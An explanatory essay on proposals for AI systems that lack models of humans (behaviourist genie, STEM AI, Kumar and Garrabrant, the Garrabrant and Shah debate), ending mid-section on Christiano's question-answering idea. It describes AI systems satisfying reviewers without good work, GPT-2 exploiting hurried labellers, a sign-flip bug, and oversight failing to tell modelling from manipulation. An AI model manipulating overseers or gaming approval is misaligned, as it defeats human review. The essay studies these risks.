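# AI systems designed without models of humans: what the design prevents and what harm it leaves unseen

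## What does it mean for an AI system to have no model of humans?

In AI safety research, a human model is any representation inside an AI system that lets the system predict what people think, do, approve of or prefer. Most AI systems in wide use have one. A few researchers have proposed building powerful systems that have no human model, or only a very coarse one. Such systems are called human-blind here. A human-blind system might design a molecule or prove a theorem with almost no information about whoever asked for the work. Without a grasp of human minds, it is poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate anyone, but also to judge whether its actions will hurt someone.

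Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit AI safety group, wrote on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, about a "behaviourist genie", an AI that carries out tasks but may model minds only through an approved class of simple models. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in February 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on safe systems that do without such models. Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at MIRI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) described "STEM AI", a system trained only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems. Garrabrant debated human modeling with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published the edited transcript that August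 as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

### Training, objectives, agents and side effects

A modern AI system is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To set these values, a training program runs the system on examples or lets it attempt a task, scores the result, and adjusts the values slightly to improve the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies what the system should represent, so it tends to end up with whatever information helped improve the score. Saying that such a system "knows" something means that its values carry information about that thing and that this information affects its output.

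The objective is the quantity that the score measures or, in a system that makes plans, the quantity the plans are meant to raise or lower. For a system that designs a city's public transport, it might be average journey time.

An agent is a system that takes actions in the world in pursuit of an objective. Hubinger contrasts agents with microscope AI, where people train a system to make predictions, then study what it has learned and make the decisions themselves. Many systems fall between the two, since a system is close to being an agent when a person follows its advice without checking it.

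A side effect is a change in the world that a system causes but its objective does not mention. Suppose the transport planner routes a new tramline across the only access road to a hospital. Journey times fall and ambulances arrive late, but the score includes only the journey times. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicitly written objectives usually omit things that people care about. The harm occurs once somebody builds the tramline, whether or not the planner is an agent.

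### What counts as a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant count two kinds of things as models of humans. The first includes models that a system learns from people's stated preferences, observed behaviour and approval, and from the real-world processes that produce these expressions of their values. The second includes attempts to model or imitate other parts of human thought and behaviour, even when nobody intended to capture preferences. They group the two together because the second kind of work usually also serves, in the end, to satisfy preferences.

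Kumar and Garrabrant then draw what they call a rough distinction between people's actual preferences and the procedures by which people evaluate them. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection, and people may not have full access to them. The procedures include approval, or what looks good to somebody with limited information and limited time to think. Human models are models of these procedures. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is a machine-learning model that predicts with high accuracy whether people would approve of an outcome, given a description of it. Such a model could correctly predict every time whether people would approve of a new railway, and its predictions would still not settle whether the railway is any good.

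No AI system has direct access to what people want on reflection. A model of humans provides only a flawed proxy for it, so a system without such a model lacks only that proxy. In this respect, the loss is smaller than it first sounds. Much of the dispute is about whether a flawed proxy is better than none.

Engineers build some human models deliberately. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes an AI system that explains itself by tracking both the model it actually works from, M^R, and the model its human partner attributes to it, M_h^R. An explanation is anything that brings M_h^R closer to M^R. (The same method allows a white lie, which moves M_h^R towards a third, false model.) Other human models are implicit. They form unintentionally when a system picks up regularities about people from traces of them in its data or its task. Both kinds count, so a designer who has only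 avoided building in a human model has not yet shown that the system lacks one.

### Four things a system may know about people

"Knowing about humans" combines several kinds of knowledge that a designer might treat separately. The transport planner could use all of them.

| Knowledge of people | What it would tell the transport planner | Treatment in the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| How they think | Why passengers avoid a dim underpass; which argument would win over a hesitant council | All withhold it; the behaviourist genie may keep a coarse version |
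| How they behave | How many passengers board at eight in the morning | A human model by definition; the genie may keep a coarse version |
| Where they are and what injures them | That people stand near platform edges and that a moving train kills | STEM AI excludes it; the other two have room for it |
| What they value | Whether ten minutes saved is worth a demolished street | None lets the system build a detailed model of it; people must put what matters into the task |

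All the proposals aim above all to exclude knowledge of how people think. Psychologists call the ability to infer this theory of mind, and *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the mental states it covers: beliefs, knowledge, emotions, desires, intentions, inferences and preferences. The worry about manipulation, discussed in the next section, is mainly about this kind of knowledge.

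It is harder to say whether a model of behaviour counts as a model of humans. A table of passenger numbers predicts what people will do but contains nothing about why, so it is a human model only in a very weak sense. Yudkowsky's term "behaviourist genie" comes from the possibility of predicting behaviour without modelling minds. The Arbital entry compares the genie to a behaviourist psychologist of B. F. Skinner's school, from the period when scientists thought it disreputable to discuss what went on inside people's heads. The entry also allows that the genie might have a somewhat richer model of some of its programmers' intentions, provided the model was still not good enough for the genie to manipulate them.

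Kumar and Garrabrant's definition does not cover body-level knowledge, meaning knowledge of where people are and what injures them, because it predicts no thought, choice or approval. A system with such knowledge could treat people as soft, warm objects of about seventy kilograms that must not be struck, crushed, poisoned or deprived of air. Their proposal therefore allows body-level knowledge, although they do not discuss it as a category. So does the genie design, in which the system is supposed to be extremely good with material objects. STEM AI excludes it, since Hubinger describes the safety case as resting on the system's "not modeling or thinking about humans in any way", and overseers are to check that the system considers nothing outside its abstract problems. Knowledge of bodies is not fully separable from knowledge of minds, though, because where a pedestrian will be in two seconds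 depends partly on what she means to do.

A system can know what people value without having those values in its objective. To a limited extent, a system can also protect something people value without representing why they value it. For example, designers can write a rule against building over a cemetery, and the system can obey it without representing why people object to building there. Kumar and Garrabrant call for roughly this approach on a much larger scale, with people, or systems that do not model people, turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to humans. They admit that it is unclear how to do this in complex domains.

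### A scale from 0 to 10

In the conversation that Bensinger published, Shah said that treating human modelling as a yes-or-no question leads to too many false statements. He suggested a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans, and Garrabrant accepted it. Shah placed no particular systems on the scale, so the positions that follow are rough illustrations.

A Go program trained by self-play has almost no model of humans. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and improved only by playing against itself, without data from human games. Its objective was to win, and a program scored the games without a human judge. It does predict an opponent's moves, but it models the opponent as a copy of itself. If a tired person blunders against it, nothing in the program represents the tiredness. The program still contains some information about humans, because people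 invented Go, and Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them.

DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids, belongs slightly higher, perhaps at 1. Its training data came from laboratories, where scientists chose which proteins to study, often for medical reasons, so the data slightly reflect human interests. Many of the proteins are human, which gives the system a good deal of information about human biochemistry but practically none about people. It could not predict any choice a person makes, and it does not represent where anyone is or what would injure them. Shah cited AlphaFold as evidence that superhuman scientific work is possible without modelling people, at least in some cases.

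A language model trained on human text is among the AI systems that model humans most. In its main phase of training, it learns to predict the next fragment of a text. The texts are a form of human behaviour, written by people with beliefs and purposes, so a representation of anger, for example, helps to predict how an angry letter continues. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system trained in a computer-generated virtual environment is significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made.

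Researchers usually test how well a language model can model people by giving it a short story and asking what the characters know or believe. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) reports a claim by Strachan and colleagues (2024) that language models' behaviour is indistinguishable from people's on various dimensions of such tasks. The paper objects that anyone listening to a real conversation can tell the difference, and that human theory of mind grows out of bodily experience, which the machine lacks. It grants, however, that a system that tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour has theory of mind in a narrow technical sense. The narrow sense is what matters here, because a system can use a prediction of someone's behaviour whether or not it understands that person.

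Further training can give a language model an even fuller model of humans. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes a language model adapted to simulate human cognitive patterns, including irrational biases and antagonism, and mechanisms of social influence, such as reciprocity and obedience to authority. The paper advises against using the resulting models for automated negotiation or political messaging.

What would the numbers on the scale count? Garrabrant's first suggestion was mutual information, a standard quantity from information theory: the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write M for the contents of the system, P for the facts about people, and H for uncertainty measured in bits. Then

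I(M; P) = H(P) − H(P | M),

where H(P | M) is the uncertainty about people that remains once M is known. Donald Hobson, who took part in the discussion afterwards, objected that this sets too low a bar. A system that contains the law of gravity already has information about people, because people fall like everything else. He proposed something closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts. With B for that background, the measure becomes

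I(M; P | B) = H(P | B) − H(P | M, B),

which counts only what the system's contents add about people to what physics already implies. Garrabrant replied that he had never meant mutual information as the actual test, and that the right concept might not exist yet. So the scale is a way of talking, with no instrument behind it.

It also uses a single number for something that can vary from area to area. A reader of the transcript, annxhe, imagined one system with the social understanding of a five-year-old and no limit on the physical tasks it could perform, and another that understood one culture well but not a second. Either might be rated 4, but quite different people would be exposed to whatever each could do.

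Shah's main claim was that a system's position on the scale depends far more on its task than on the source of its training feedback. A system built to do physics stays low even if people train it, and one built for sales or marketing ends up high however it is trained. Garrabrant pointed to an exception, which Shah provisionally accepted, at least for physics-style systems. The exception is process-level feedback, in which people judge how the system reasoned rather than only its results. Results in physics may have little to do with humans, but judgements about reasoning contain a lot of information about the people who make them. Shah guessed that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up, and would add about 1 per cent in a marketing system.

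Both guesses fit a simple picture in which process-level feedback adds the same amount of information about people to each task. Suppose it adds 9 units. A physics task that carried 1 unit would then carry ten times as much, while a marketing task that already carried 900 would carry only 1 per cent more. If this is roughly right, the method of supervision matters most for the systems that are supposed to stay near 0. Garrabrant agreed that the feedback added little information in the marketing case, but he still felt that it moved even that system somewhat closer to manipulation.

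## Why would anyone withhold a model of humans from an AI system?

People will want to check the work of a very capable AI system before they act on it. In a 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant argued mainly that a human model undermines this check. A system that has learned what its reviewers like may satisfy them without having done good work, and the reviewers will find it hard to notice. The post also gave an argument about programming errors and some smaller ones. Two years later, Garrabrant said that it had left out the reason he now found strongest.

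### The transport designer and its reviewers

Suppose engineers have built a very capable system and want it to design the public transport of a new city. They think the system is safe but are not sure, so they run it in a sandbox, cut off from the outside world. They give it data about a made-up city, and then about stranger made-up cities to test it under unfamiliar conditions. The designs look sensible and are supported by arguments, measurements and other evidence. Should the engineers now give the system the real city's data and build what it proposes?

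Kumar and Garrabrant argue that reviewers have more reason to trust a transit design they approve of if the system that produced it has no model of humans. Such a system can use knowledge of trams and traffic but not of the reviewers, so a design that impresses them probably does so because it is good. A system with a human model can use both kinds of knowledge. Both often favour the same design, but when they don't, the reviewers will favour the one that looks good, because they can't directly measure what people would want on reflection and must rely on their own judgement. How much this matters depends on how hard the task is. If it is easier to produce a bad network with a persuasive case than a good network, the reviewers should expect to be fooled.

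The engineers have lost an independent audit, meaning a check by people whose judgement the system has not learned to predict or please. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the situation to an exam. A student's mark reflects her knowledge of the subject fairly well if she Studies the subject itself, but if she studies past papers, it reflects her skill at passing exams, and the higher the mark, the less it reveals about her knowledge. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

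Some invented numbers help to show the size of the effect. Let g be the share of a system's candidate designs that are good, a the share of good designs that pass human review, and b the share of bad designs that pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing design is good is

P(good | pass) = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

Suppose that 20 per cent of the designs are good and that reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system has no information about the reviewers, they might also pass 10 per cent of the bad designs. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. If the system has learned what reviewers like, and they pass 60 per cent of the bad designs, the probability falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 0.27. It was 0.20 before the review, so the review gives the engineers very little information.

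The table applies the same invented shares to a batch of 1,000 designs and adds two further cases.

| Share of bad designs that pass | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 180 | 160 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 180 | 480 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 180 | 720 | 0.20 |

In the last row, bad designs pass review as often as good ones, so the review is worthless. Stricter reviewers would help only until the system learned the stricter standard.

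The calculation keeps g, the share of good designs, at 20 per cent throughout. This favours the argument for withholding a human model, because a system that knows what passengers want may well propose better networks. With 60 per cent of bad designs still passing, g would have to rise to 60 per cent to bring the probability back to 0.69. A human model would therefore have to triple the share of good designs to make up for the damage it does to the review.

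Leaving out the human model protects the audit only partly. When reviewers find a flaw, the engineers reject the design, alter it and try again. Over many rounds, they tend to keep versions whose flaws the reviewers cannot see. In the table, this would be a gradual move from the first row towards the second. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it the weaker selection pressure, because engineers redesign a system far less often than a training program adjusts it.

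The audit argument matters most where human judgement is the only check available. It matters less for a game of Go or a formal proof, because a computer can verify who won or whether the proof is valid without relying on anyone's approval. Public transport is an awkward example in one respect because, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede, it is hard even to state the task without mentioning the people who will ride the trams.

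### Labellers who liked copying

An OpenAI experiment is a mild, real example of the audit problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human judgements. Hired labellers picked the best of four possible outputs. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusted GPT-2 to raise the score that the reward model gave its outputs. This kind of reward model is plainly a model of humans, because it is trained only to predict their approval.

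OpenAI used 60,000 human judgements to train GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The model mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news. Labellers nevertheless preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that labellers in a hurry had used copying as a quick way to choose between summaries.

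Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose judgements trained it, since a high score then shows only that the training fitted those people. Judged by the labellers alone, their results would have looked very successful. The researchers found the mismatch by reading the summaries themselves, which was closer to an independent audit.

Training also applied selection pressure far more often than engineers could by hand. A training run scored about two million outputs, while the team retrained the reward model on fresh judgements only 19 times after the initial training.

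Copying kept most of the summaries truthful, which makes the case less damning. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries accurate. For a version of GPT-2 trained to imitate the human-written summaries, the figures were only 19 and 8. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, so the labellers were partly getting what they had been told to look for. GPT-2 needed no insight into the labellers' haste, because training rewarded outputs that suited their habits.

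### Errors that depend on what people want

A programming error can make a system's behaviour depend on its knowledge in ways nobody intended. If the system knows a lot about human preferences, the faulty behaviour can depend on those preferences, which Kumar and Garrabrant think is more dangerous than faulty behaviour unrelated to them. They want every system that closely resembles the intended design to be safe, since the builders may end up with one of those instead. As a toy example, they consider a system that pursues the opposite of its intended objective because somebody got the sign wrong. They would rather this happened to a system that solves puzzles than to one whose objective refers to human preferences.

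Seven months after their post, OpenAI reported that it had made this mistake. The accident happened in the same GPT-2 project, on a task in which the model had to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Write x for the opening passage and y for a continuation. The reward model gave the pair a score r(x, y). Training was meant to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

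where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this training began, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term penalises drift away from the original model. Without it, the search for high scores leads to incoherent text.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but Ziegler and colleagues explain that the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The resulting model optimised for the lowest scores while still writing natural English, as though training had maximised −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

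Labellers had instructions to give the lowest scores to sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text, however cheerful it was. The model soon produced nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested that letting any labeller halt the training could have prevented it, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line.

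The reward model had learned what people rated worst, and the reversed sign trained the system to produce it. The same error would have made AlphaGo Zero extremely good at losing at Go.

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defines a "hyperexistential" risk as the risk of an AI whose effects are worse than everyone dying quickly. Suppose that a powerful AI contains V, a complete and exact statement of human values. V identifies the worst possible world as well as the best, so an AI that maximises V differs very little in design from one that maximises −V. A single error might be enough to turn the first into the second.

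One apparent remedy is to add a decoy to the AI's objective. The objective becomes U = V + W, where W treats some trivial event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on paper, as the worst possible outcome. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with paper bearing that string, which is a disaster but involves no torture. Yudkowsky argues that the decoy would fail because a sufficiently capable AI would notice that the event was likely to happen only because its own objective singled it out, and would have a reason to remove W when designing its successor. A modified decoy could use an event that would sometimes happen anyway, with a weight small enough that the AI would spend little effort on preventing it.

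Yudkowsky's deeper solution is to build early systems for limited tasks and never try to represent human values in full, especially the parts that identify what people dislike more than death. Such a system could avoid all large effects except those its operators had approved. Flipping the sign of its objective might still make it kill everyone, since he thinks anything powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to something that could destroy it. But the system would lack the information needed to find anything worse. He also allows for a system that learns from human labels, provided the labellers put death and everything worse under a single label, "bad". The GPT-2 instructions instead singled out a particular kind of text as strongly negative, which gave the reversed objective a specific target.

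This ignorance also has a drawback. One reader on Arbital pointed out that a system unable to tell death from a fate worse than death would be indifferent between them if forced to bring about one. Another doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because valuing something means preferring it to an alternative. For example, to learn that people value being free of pain, a system has to compare that state with pain.

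Participants in an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed about whether the GPT-2 accident makes the extreme scenario more likely. One objected that a reversed sign would lead to the worst outcome only if the AI had a correct description of human welfare, since otherwise it would merely use people as fuel and building material. This is a reason to worry less about systems with crude models of humans, and it is also Yudkowsky's reason for keeping those models crude. Another participant put the chance at under one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The participant argued that engineers would turn it off, as OpenAI had, but nobody at OpenAI stopped the run, which ended before the team found the bug.

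The same participant thought the error more plausible in a system that knew a lot about the world before anyone gave it a goal. GPT-2 at least partly fit this description, since it had learned to write English before the further training began. The accident is good evidence that a sign error can make a system use what it knows about people's preferences against them. It is very weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because the system could only write text and the bug was easy to see once somebody looked.

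### Manipulation, threats and simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant list two other ways a bug could do more harm in a system with a human model. A faulty system might hide its activities, break through security or manipulate its operators, all of which are easier with a model that predicts people's mistakes and reactions well. They also regard an accurate model of humans as very close in design to a successful manipulator, and later experiments bear on this claim.

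The other reason is that an outsider might threaten the system. If an AI cares about human values and contains an accurate description of them, someone who wants something from it can threaten to violate them. Yudkowsky adds that the most effective threat is the worst possible outcome by those values, so an AI that can identify that outcome gives a blackmailer a reason to make it possible. If a system cares only about solving puzzles, a blackmailer has much less to threaten.

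A further concern, which does not depend on bugs, is that some computations might amount to beings that feel pain or pleasure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls treating such beings badly "mind crime". A sufficiently detailed model of a person might share whatever makes people's suffering matter. If so, a system could do serious wrong just by working out how someone would react to being hurt.

The remaining concern is unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a program that searches for a good way to predict them may find a component that also pursues goals, and those goals may differ from the builders'. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this strictly more likely in a system built to predict preferences, but they think the increase is small. They give no estimate for mind crime or threats. They note that their arguments about mind crime and unexpected agents depend more than the others on the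 claim that modelling preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like. They did not intend the arguments to be decisive, even taken together.

### Telling one kind of thinking from another

In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said the reason he had come to find strongest concerns what overseers can see when they examine a system's internal workings.

Withholding a model of humans can make an AI system easier to oversee. Suppose a system that writes safety reports predicts that its reader will skip the appendix. It could use this prediction to move an important warning to the first page or to bury the warning in the appendix, and the two internal processes may look almost identical. An overseer who permits human models has to distinguish between these uses, but if such models are forbidden, the overseer only has to notice that a system which should be reasoning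 about physics is modelling a reader at all.

Garrabrant thought that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to distinguish a system thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope for the harder task of distinguishing a system that was trying to manipulate its overseer from one that was modelling the overseer legitimately. When he now calls modelling "close" to manipulation, he mainly means that people would struggle to tell the two apart. He also thinks that a system doing one is fairly likely to slip into doing the other, but his argument needs only the first claim.

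The proposed rule forbids harmless modelling of humans along with the harmful kind. Shah said that anyone who took this approach should probably also exclude reasoning about agents in general, since a system could use such reasoning to plan against its overseers. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about humans, but he worried that very powerful systems might need it to accomplish anything.

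Shah agreed that overseeing a system is harder when its legitimate work resembles manipulation, but he was less pessimistic about the task. He suggested that overseers could train the system on cases chosen to provoke bad behaviour, look for an internal signal that accompanies deception, or examine what the system would have done in other circumstances. He also had some hope, with many caveats, that training usually produces the behaviour its designers intended. The two men disagreed here about how good the tools for inspecting AI systems will become, and neither offered a measurement to settle it.

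### The price of keeping people out

Shah's main counterargument is that keeping human models out of a system also removes a way of making it safe. Process-level feedback lets people correct a system's reasoning, but it also carries information about them, so a designer who wants to exclude human models has to give up most of it and train on results alone.

The system must then discover for itself how to reason. Garrabrant compared this to running a large evolution and acknowledged the danger that the system might work in an alien way that people would find hard to understand. Training on results rewards any method that gets the right answers, including one that will fail badly on problems the training did not cover. When Shah summed this up as a lack of process-level feedback that could leave the system's reasoning "wild", Garrabrant replied that, put that way, it might obviously be the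 larger of the two risks, though he was not sure.

Garrabrant and Shah spent much of the exchange on whether people could teach a system to reason without teaching it about themselves. Their example was iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which a system learns from people who work on problems with the help of AI assistants. Garrabrant suggested that there might be a core of good decision-making that people can use but cannot write as code, and that has nothing specifically human about it. If so, people could pass it on safely. He thought that the best version of the method should work almost as well on physics problems if well-intentioned aliens took the people's place. Shah leaned towards the view that good reasoning does not separate cleanly from what humans want. Garrabrant also saw a difficulty in the method's use of human oversight, which may bring in the richness of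 human thought even when the physics does not.

This problem has partial solutions. The people in such a method could supply only results, or an automatic score could replace them, but Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this would discard most of what attracts supporters to these methods. Designers could also build in some of what they already know about good decision-making, which would shorten the search without requiring anyone to judge each step. Garrabrant was not too worried about the information about humans this would leak.

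Garrabrant called the two risks different in kind, and Shah accepted this. Training a system on people's judgements risks leaving overseers unable to tell helpful modelling from manipulation, while training it without them risks producing reasoning that nobody taught it and nobody understands. Better tools for detecting thoughts about people would do little to make alien reasoning about physics trustworthy, and better feedback on reasoning would give the system more of the information about people that makes manipulation hard to spot. The risks can't be added up because they have no common scale. Shah's made-up "10x" and "1%" don't provide one, since they describe amounts of information, not danger.

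Garrabrant concluded from this that researchers should work on both approaches. He was dissatisfied with every plan he knew of, and he thought investigation might show that systems without human models carried lower risks. Shah thought the approach with human feedback was many orders of magnitude more likely to work when he considered the whole plan, including his doubts about how useful a system without human models could be, though this too was a guess. The conversation left him slightly more interested in systems without human models, because he now thought process-level feedback might be introducing unnecessary risks, but he still would not have put resources into them.

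## What designs without human models have been proposed?

A designer can try to keep knowledge of people out of an AI system in several ways. Yudkowsky would limit the kinds of models the system may form. Hubinger would limit the problems the system trains on and then inspect its thinking. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, considered hiding facts about people from a question-answering system. Other researchers train systems without human data, mostly because they expect this to make the systems more capable.

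### The behaviourist genie

Yudkowsky's behaviourist genie may study steel, proteins or rockets in unlimited detail, but a whitelist of approved models limits how closely it may represent a mind. The limit applies to AI minds as well as human ones, and possibly to the genie's own. On Arbital, Yudkowsky lists five aims for the design:

- (a) to avoid mind crime when the genie models humans
- (b) to avoid modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations
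- (c) to avoid manipulation of the programmers
- (d) to avoid mind crime in the genie's internal processes
- (e) to make self-improvement somewhat less accessible

In 2022, Yudkowsky gave a reason for a design to avoid modelling aliens as well as humans, in a passage of fiction about a deliberately limited machine. Such a machine might consider the possibility that hostile aliens had built its surroundings and would penalise it unless it influenced its operators in a certain way. If it acted on that possibility, aliens who may not exist would be shaping its behaviour. A machine that never models such minds would have no way to reason like this.

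Yudkowsky sketches two ways to build the genie. The more ambitious is a cleanly designed AI that may be able to rewrite itself. It detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about a mind, and passes it to the approved models. Suppose the genie has to predict when a steelworks will deliver a girder, and the workers are about to vote on a strike. It would have to recognise that the delivery date now depends on what people think, and fall back on something like a table of how long past strikes lasted.

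This self-modifying genie might need a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies a computation as definitely not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the genie might consider, have no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the genie to do its work. These requirements conflict, since a test that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but would leave the genie unable to think. The genie's subprograms and its changes to itself would need a similar test. The genie would also have to reliably detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans only partly affect. It would have to keep all these restrictions each time it rewrote itself, even where they made its predictions worse.

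Aliens are easier than people to exclude from the genie's model of the world. We haven't seen any aliens, so Yudkowsky expects that leaving them out would not damage the rest of the model. People, however, have affected almost everything the genie would work on.

The more modest version cannot improve itself. Its programmers know every algorithm it runs and have shaped its abilities so that it is poor at modelling humans. Monitors must approve each new subject before the system may study it, so they can refuse to let it study how to manipulate programmers. A human model could still form somewhere the monitors are not looking. The checking is also laborious. Yudkowsky imagines a system that tries to open a new area of human modelling once a second, with a person checking every attempt. If each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be working at all times.

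Yudkowsky writes that even with a working whitelist, the genie would need most of what any safe task-performing AI needs, including corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown from its operators). He calls the limit on understanding minds a very severe restriction because it blocks some obvious ways for an AI to learn what its operators want when they give a command. There may also be no class of models that is rich enough to be useful but too limited to be dangerous.

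In a comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Christiano doubted that the idea deserved much attention. He wrote that it would be shocking if people gave up so much ability for safety, and he thought the restriction would not make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control until it starts to think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble by another route. This is a good argument against relying on the whitelist as the main protection. It is weaker if the whitelist is a backup against undiscovered faults, which is how Yudkowsky later used it.

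### Keeping domains of thought separate

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of principles for an AI that has to carry out one limited task without causing a disaster. The list appears in an online novel he was co-writing, in which a civilisation has worked out how to build such an AI in a hurry. He intended the principles to overlap, so that several would independently stop the same failure.

The list includes behaviourism, a rule against modelling other minds in enough detail to predict them accurately. It also includes a principle Yudkowsky calls "domaining", under which the machine should learn only what it needs to understand its task and conduct most of its searches for solutions inside one domain at a time. Yudkowsky thinks many of the threats come from reasoning across domains. In his example, a machine designing part of a molecular manipulator, a device for handling matter at the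 scale of molecules, should not also be reasoning about its operators, even with the crude models that behaviourism permits.

Separating domains can protect people where a whitelist alone would not. Suppose the machine has a crude model of its operators, which predicts only that they reject any design longer than ten pages. The model is harmless when the machine uses it only to format a report. If the machine can also use it while searching for a design, it may find that deleting the page on toxic by-products gets the design accepted. With separate domains, the machine still has the model but cannot use it in the search.

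Under another principle on the list, Yudkowsky would have the machine think, as far as possible, in concepts that its operators already use, so that they can inspect its plans directly. This removes a reason for the machine to model its operators. If a plan is beyond human understanding, the machine can explain it only by choosing words that put the operators' brains into a state it counts as "understanding", which is uncomfortably similar to manipulation.

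He gives no mechanism for separating domains. In the discussion that preceded the list, he remarked that ideas on this level had always seemed easy to propose and harder to solve. Another participant suggested a partial test, which would use many small datasets from unrelated tasks to check that an AI that proves theorems cannot also learn to model human behaviour. The test would help show whether the machine had learned more than its task required, but not whether it was keeping separate two domains that it does need.

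### STEM AI

Hubinger's STEM AI permits no human models, not even crude ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* proposes that people use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what a system represents internally, to check that the system is not modeling anything outside its sandbox, the abstract problems it trains on. This sandbox limits subject matter. Cutting a computer off from the internet would not be enough, because a system on an isolated computer can still model the person at the keyboard. The choice of training problems removes most of the material from which a human model could form, and the inspection is meant to catch an implicit human model that forms anyway.

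Hubinger calls a proposal "outer aligned" if people would be happy with a system that really pursued its training objective, and "inner aligned" if training reliably produces a system that pursues it. He thinks STEM AI is probably not outer aligned, because the best possible solver of science problems would have convergent instrumental goals (goals useful for almost any purpose) that put it at odds with people. For example, a system that tries to prove as many theorems as possible has a use for every computer, including the ones that run hospitals, even if it doesn't know what a hospital is.

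The hope is that a real STEM AI stays well short of this limit because it never considers anything outside its problems. Hubinger points out that this is not quite enough, since a model that thinks only about its sandbox could still create other models that think about what lies outside. Suppose its operators ask it for a program that compresses long strings of symbols as tightly as possible, which is a purely mathematical task, and it writes an excellent learning program. If somebody then runs that program on a million emails, the program will learn a great deal about the people who wrote them, even though the STEM AI could have passed every inspection without ever representing a person.

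Hubinger considers two remedies and finds it unclear which is right. One is to ban optimisation inside the model, so that it never runs its own search for whatever best meets a goal. The other is to allow such searches but require them to be myopic, meaning the model picks its output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later effects. He hopes either condition would be easier to enforce in a system without human models, because modelling an agent such as a person makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

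A ban on optimisation is hard to reconcile with engineering, where the task is often to find the best design. In his discussion of microscope AI, Hubinger doubts that anyone can cleanly separate modelling from optimising. A model that can tell its users which action is best for some goal probably runs a search to find it. Myopia suits engineering better, but it would not obviously prevent the accident with the emails. A myopic system could write the same learning program simply because the program compresses well.

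STEM AI also cannot help with research on aligning other AI systems with people, because that work would require it to think about people, which would undermine the argument for its safety. Hubinger warns that its discoveries could make advanced AI much easier to build without making that AI more likely to be aligned. He suggests that work on whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain on a computer, might reduce the problem, though he is unsure. That work would also use a system designed without human models to help build an extremely detailed one. People also disagree about whether solving science problems alone would be valuable enough to justify the restriction.

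### Hiding people from a system that answers questions

Christiano's June 2021 idea has the narrower purpose of getting honest answers. Suppose people train a system by asking it questions and rewarding the answers they think are correct. The system might learn to report what it believes as well as it can, which Christiano calls the "intended policy" in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. It might instead learn to predict what a person would answer, which he calls the "instrumental policy". Both policies earn the same reward as long as the people are right.

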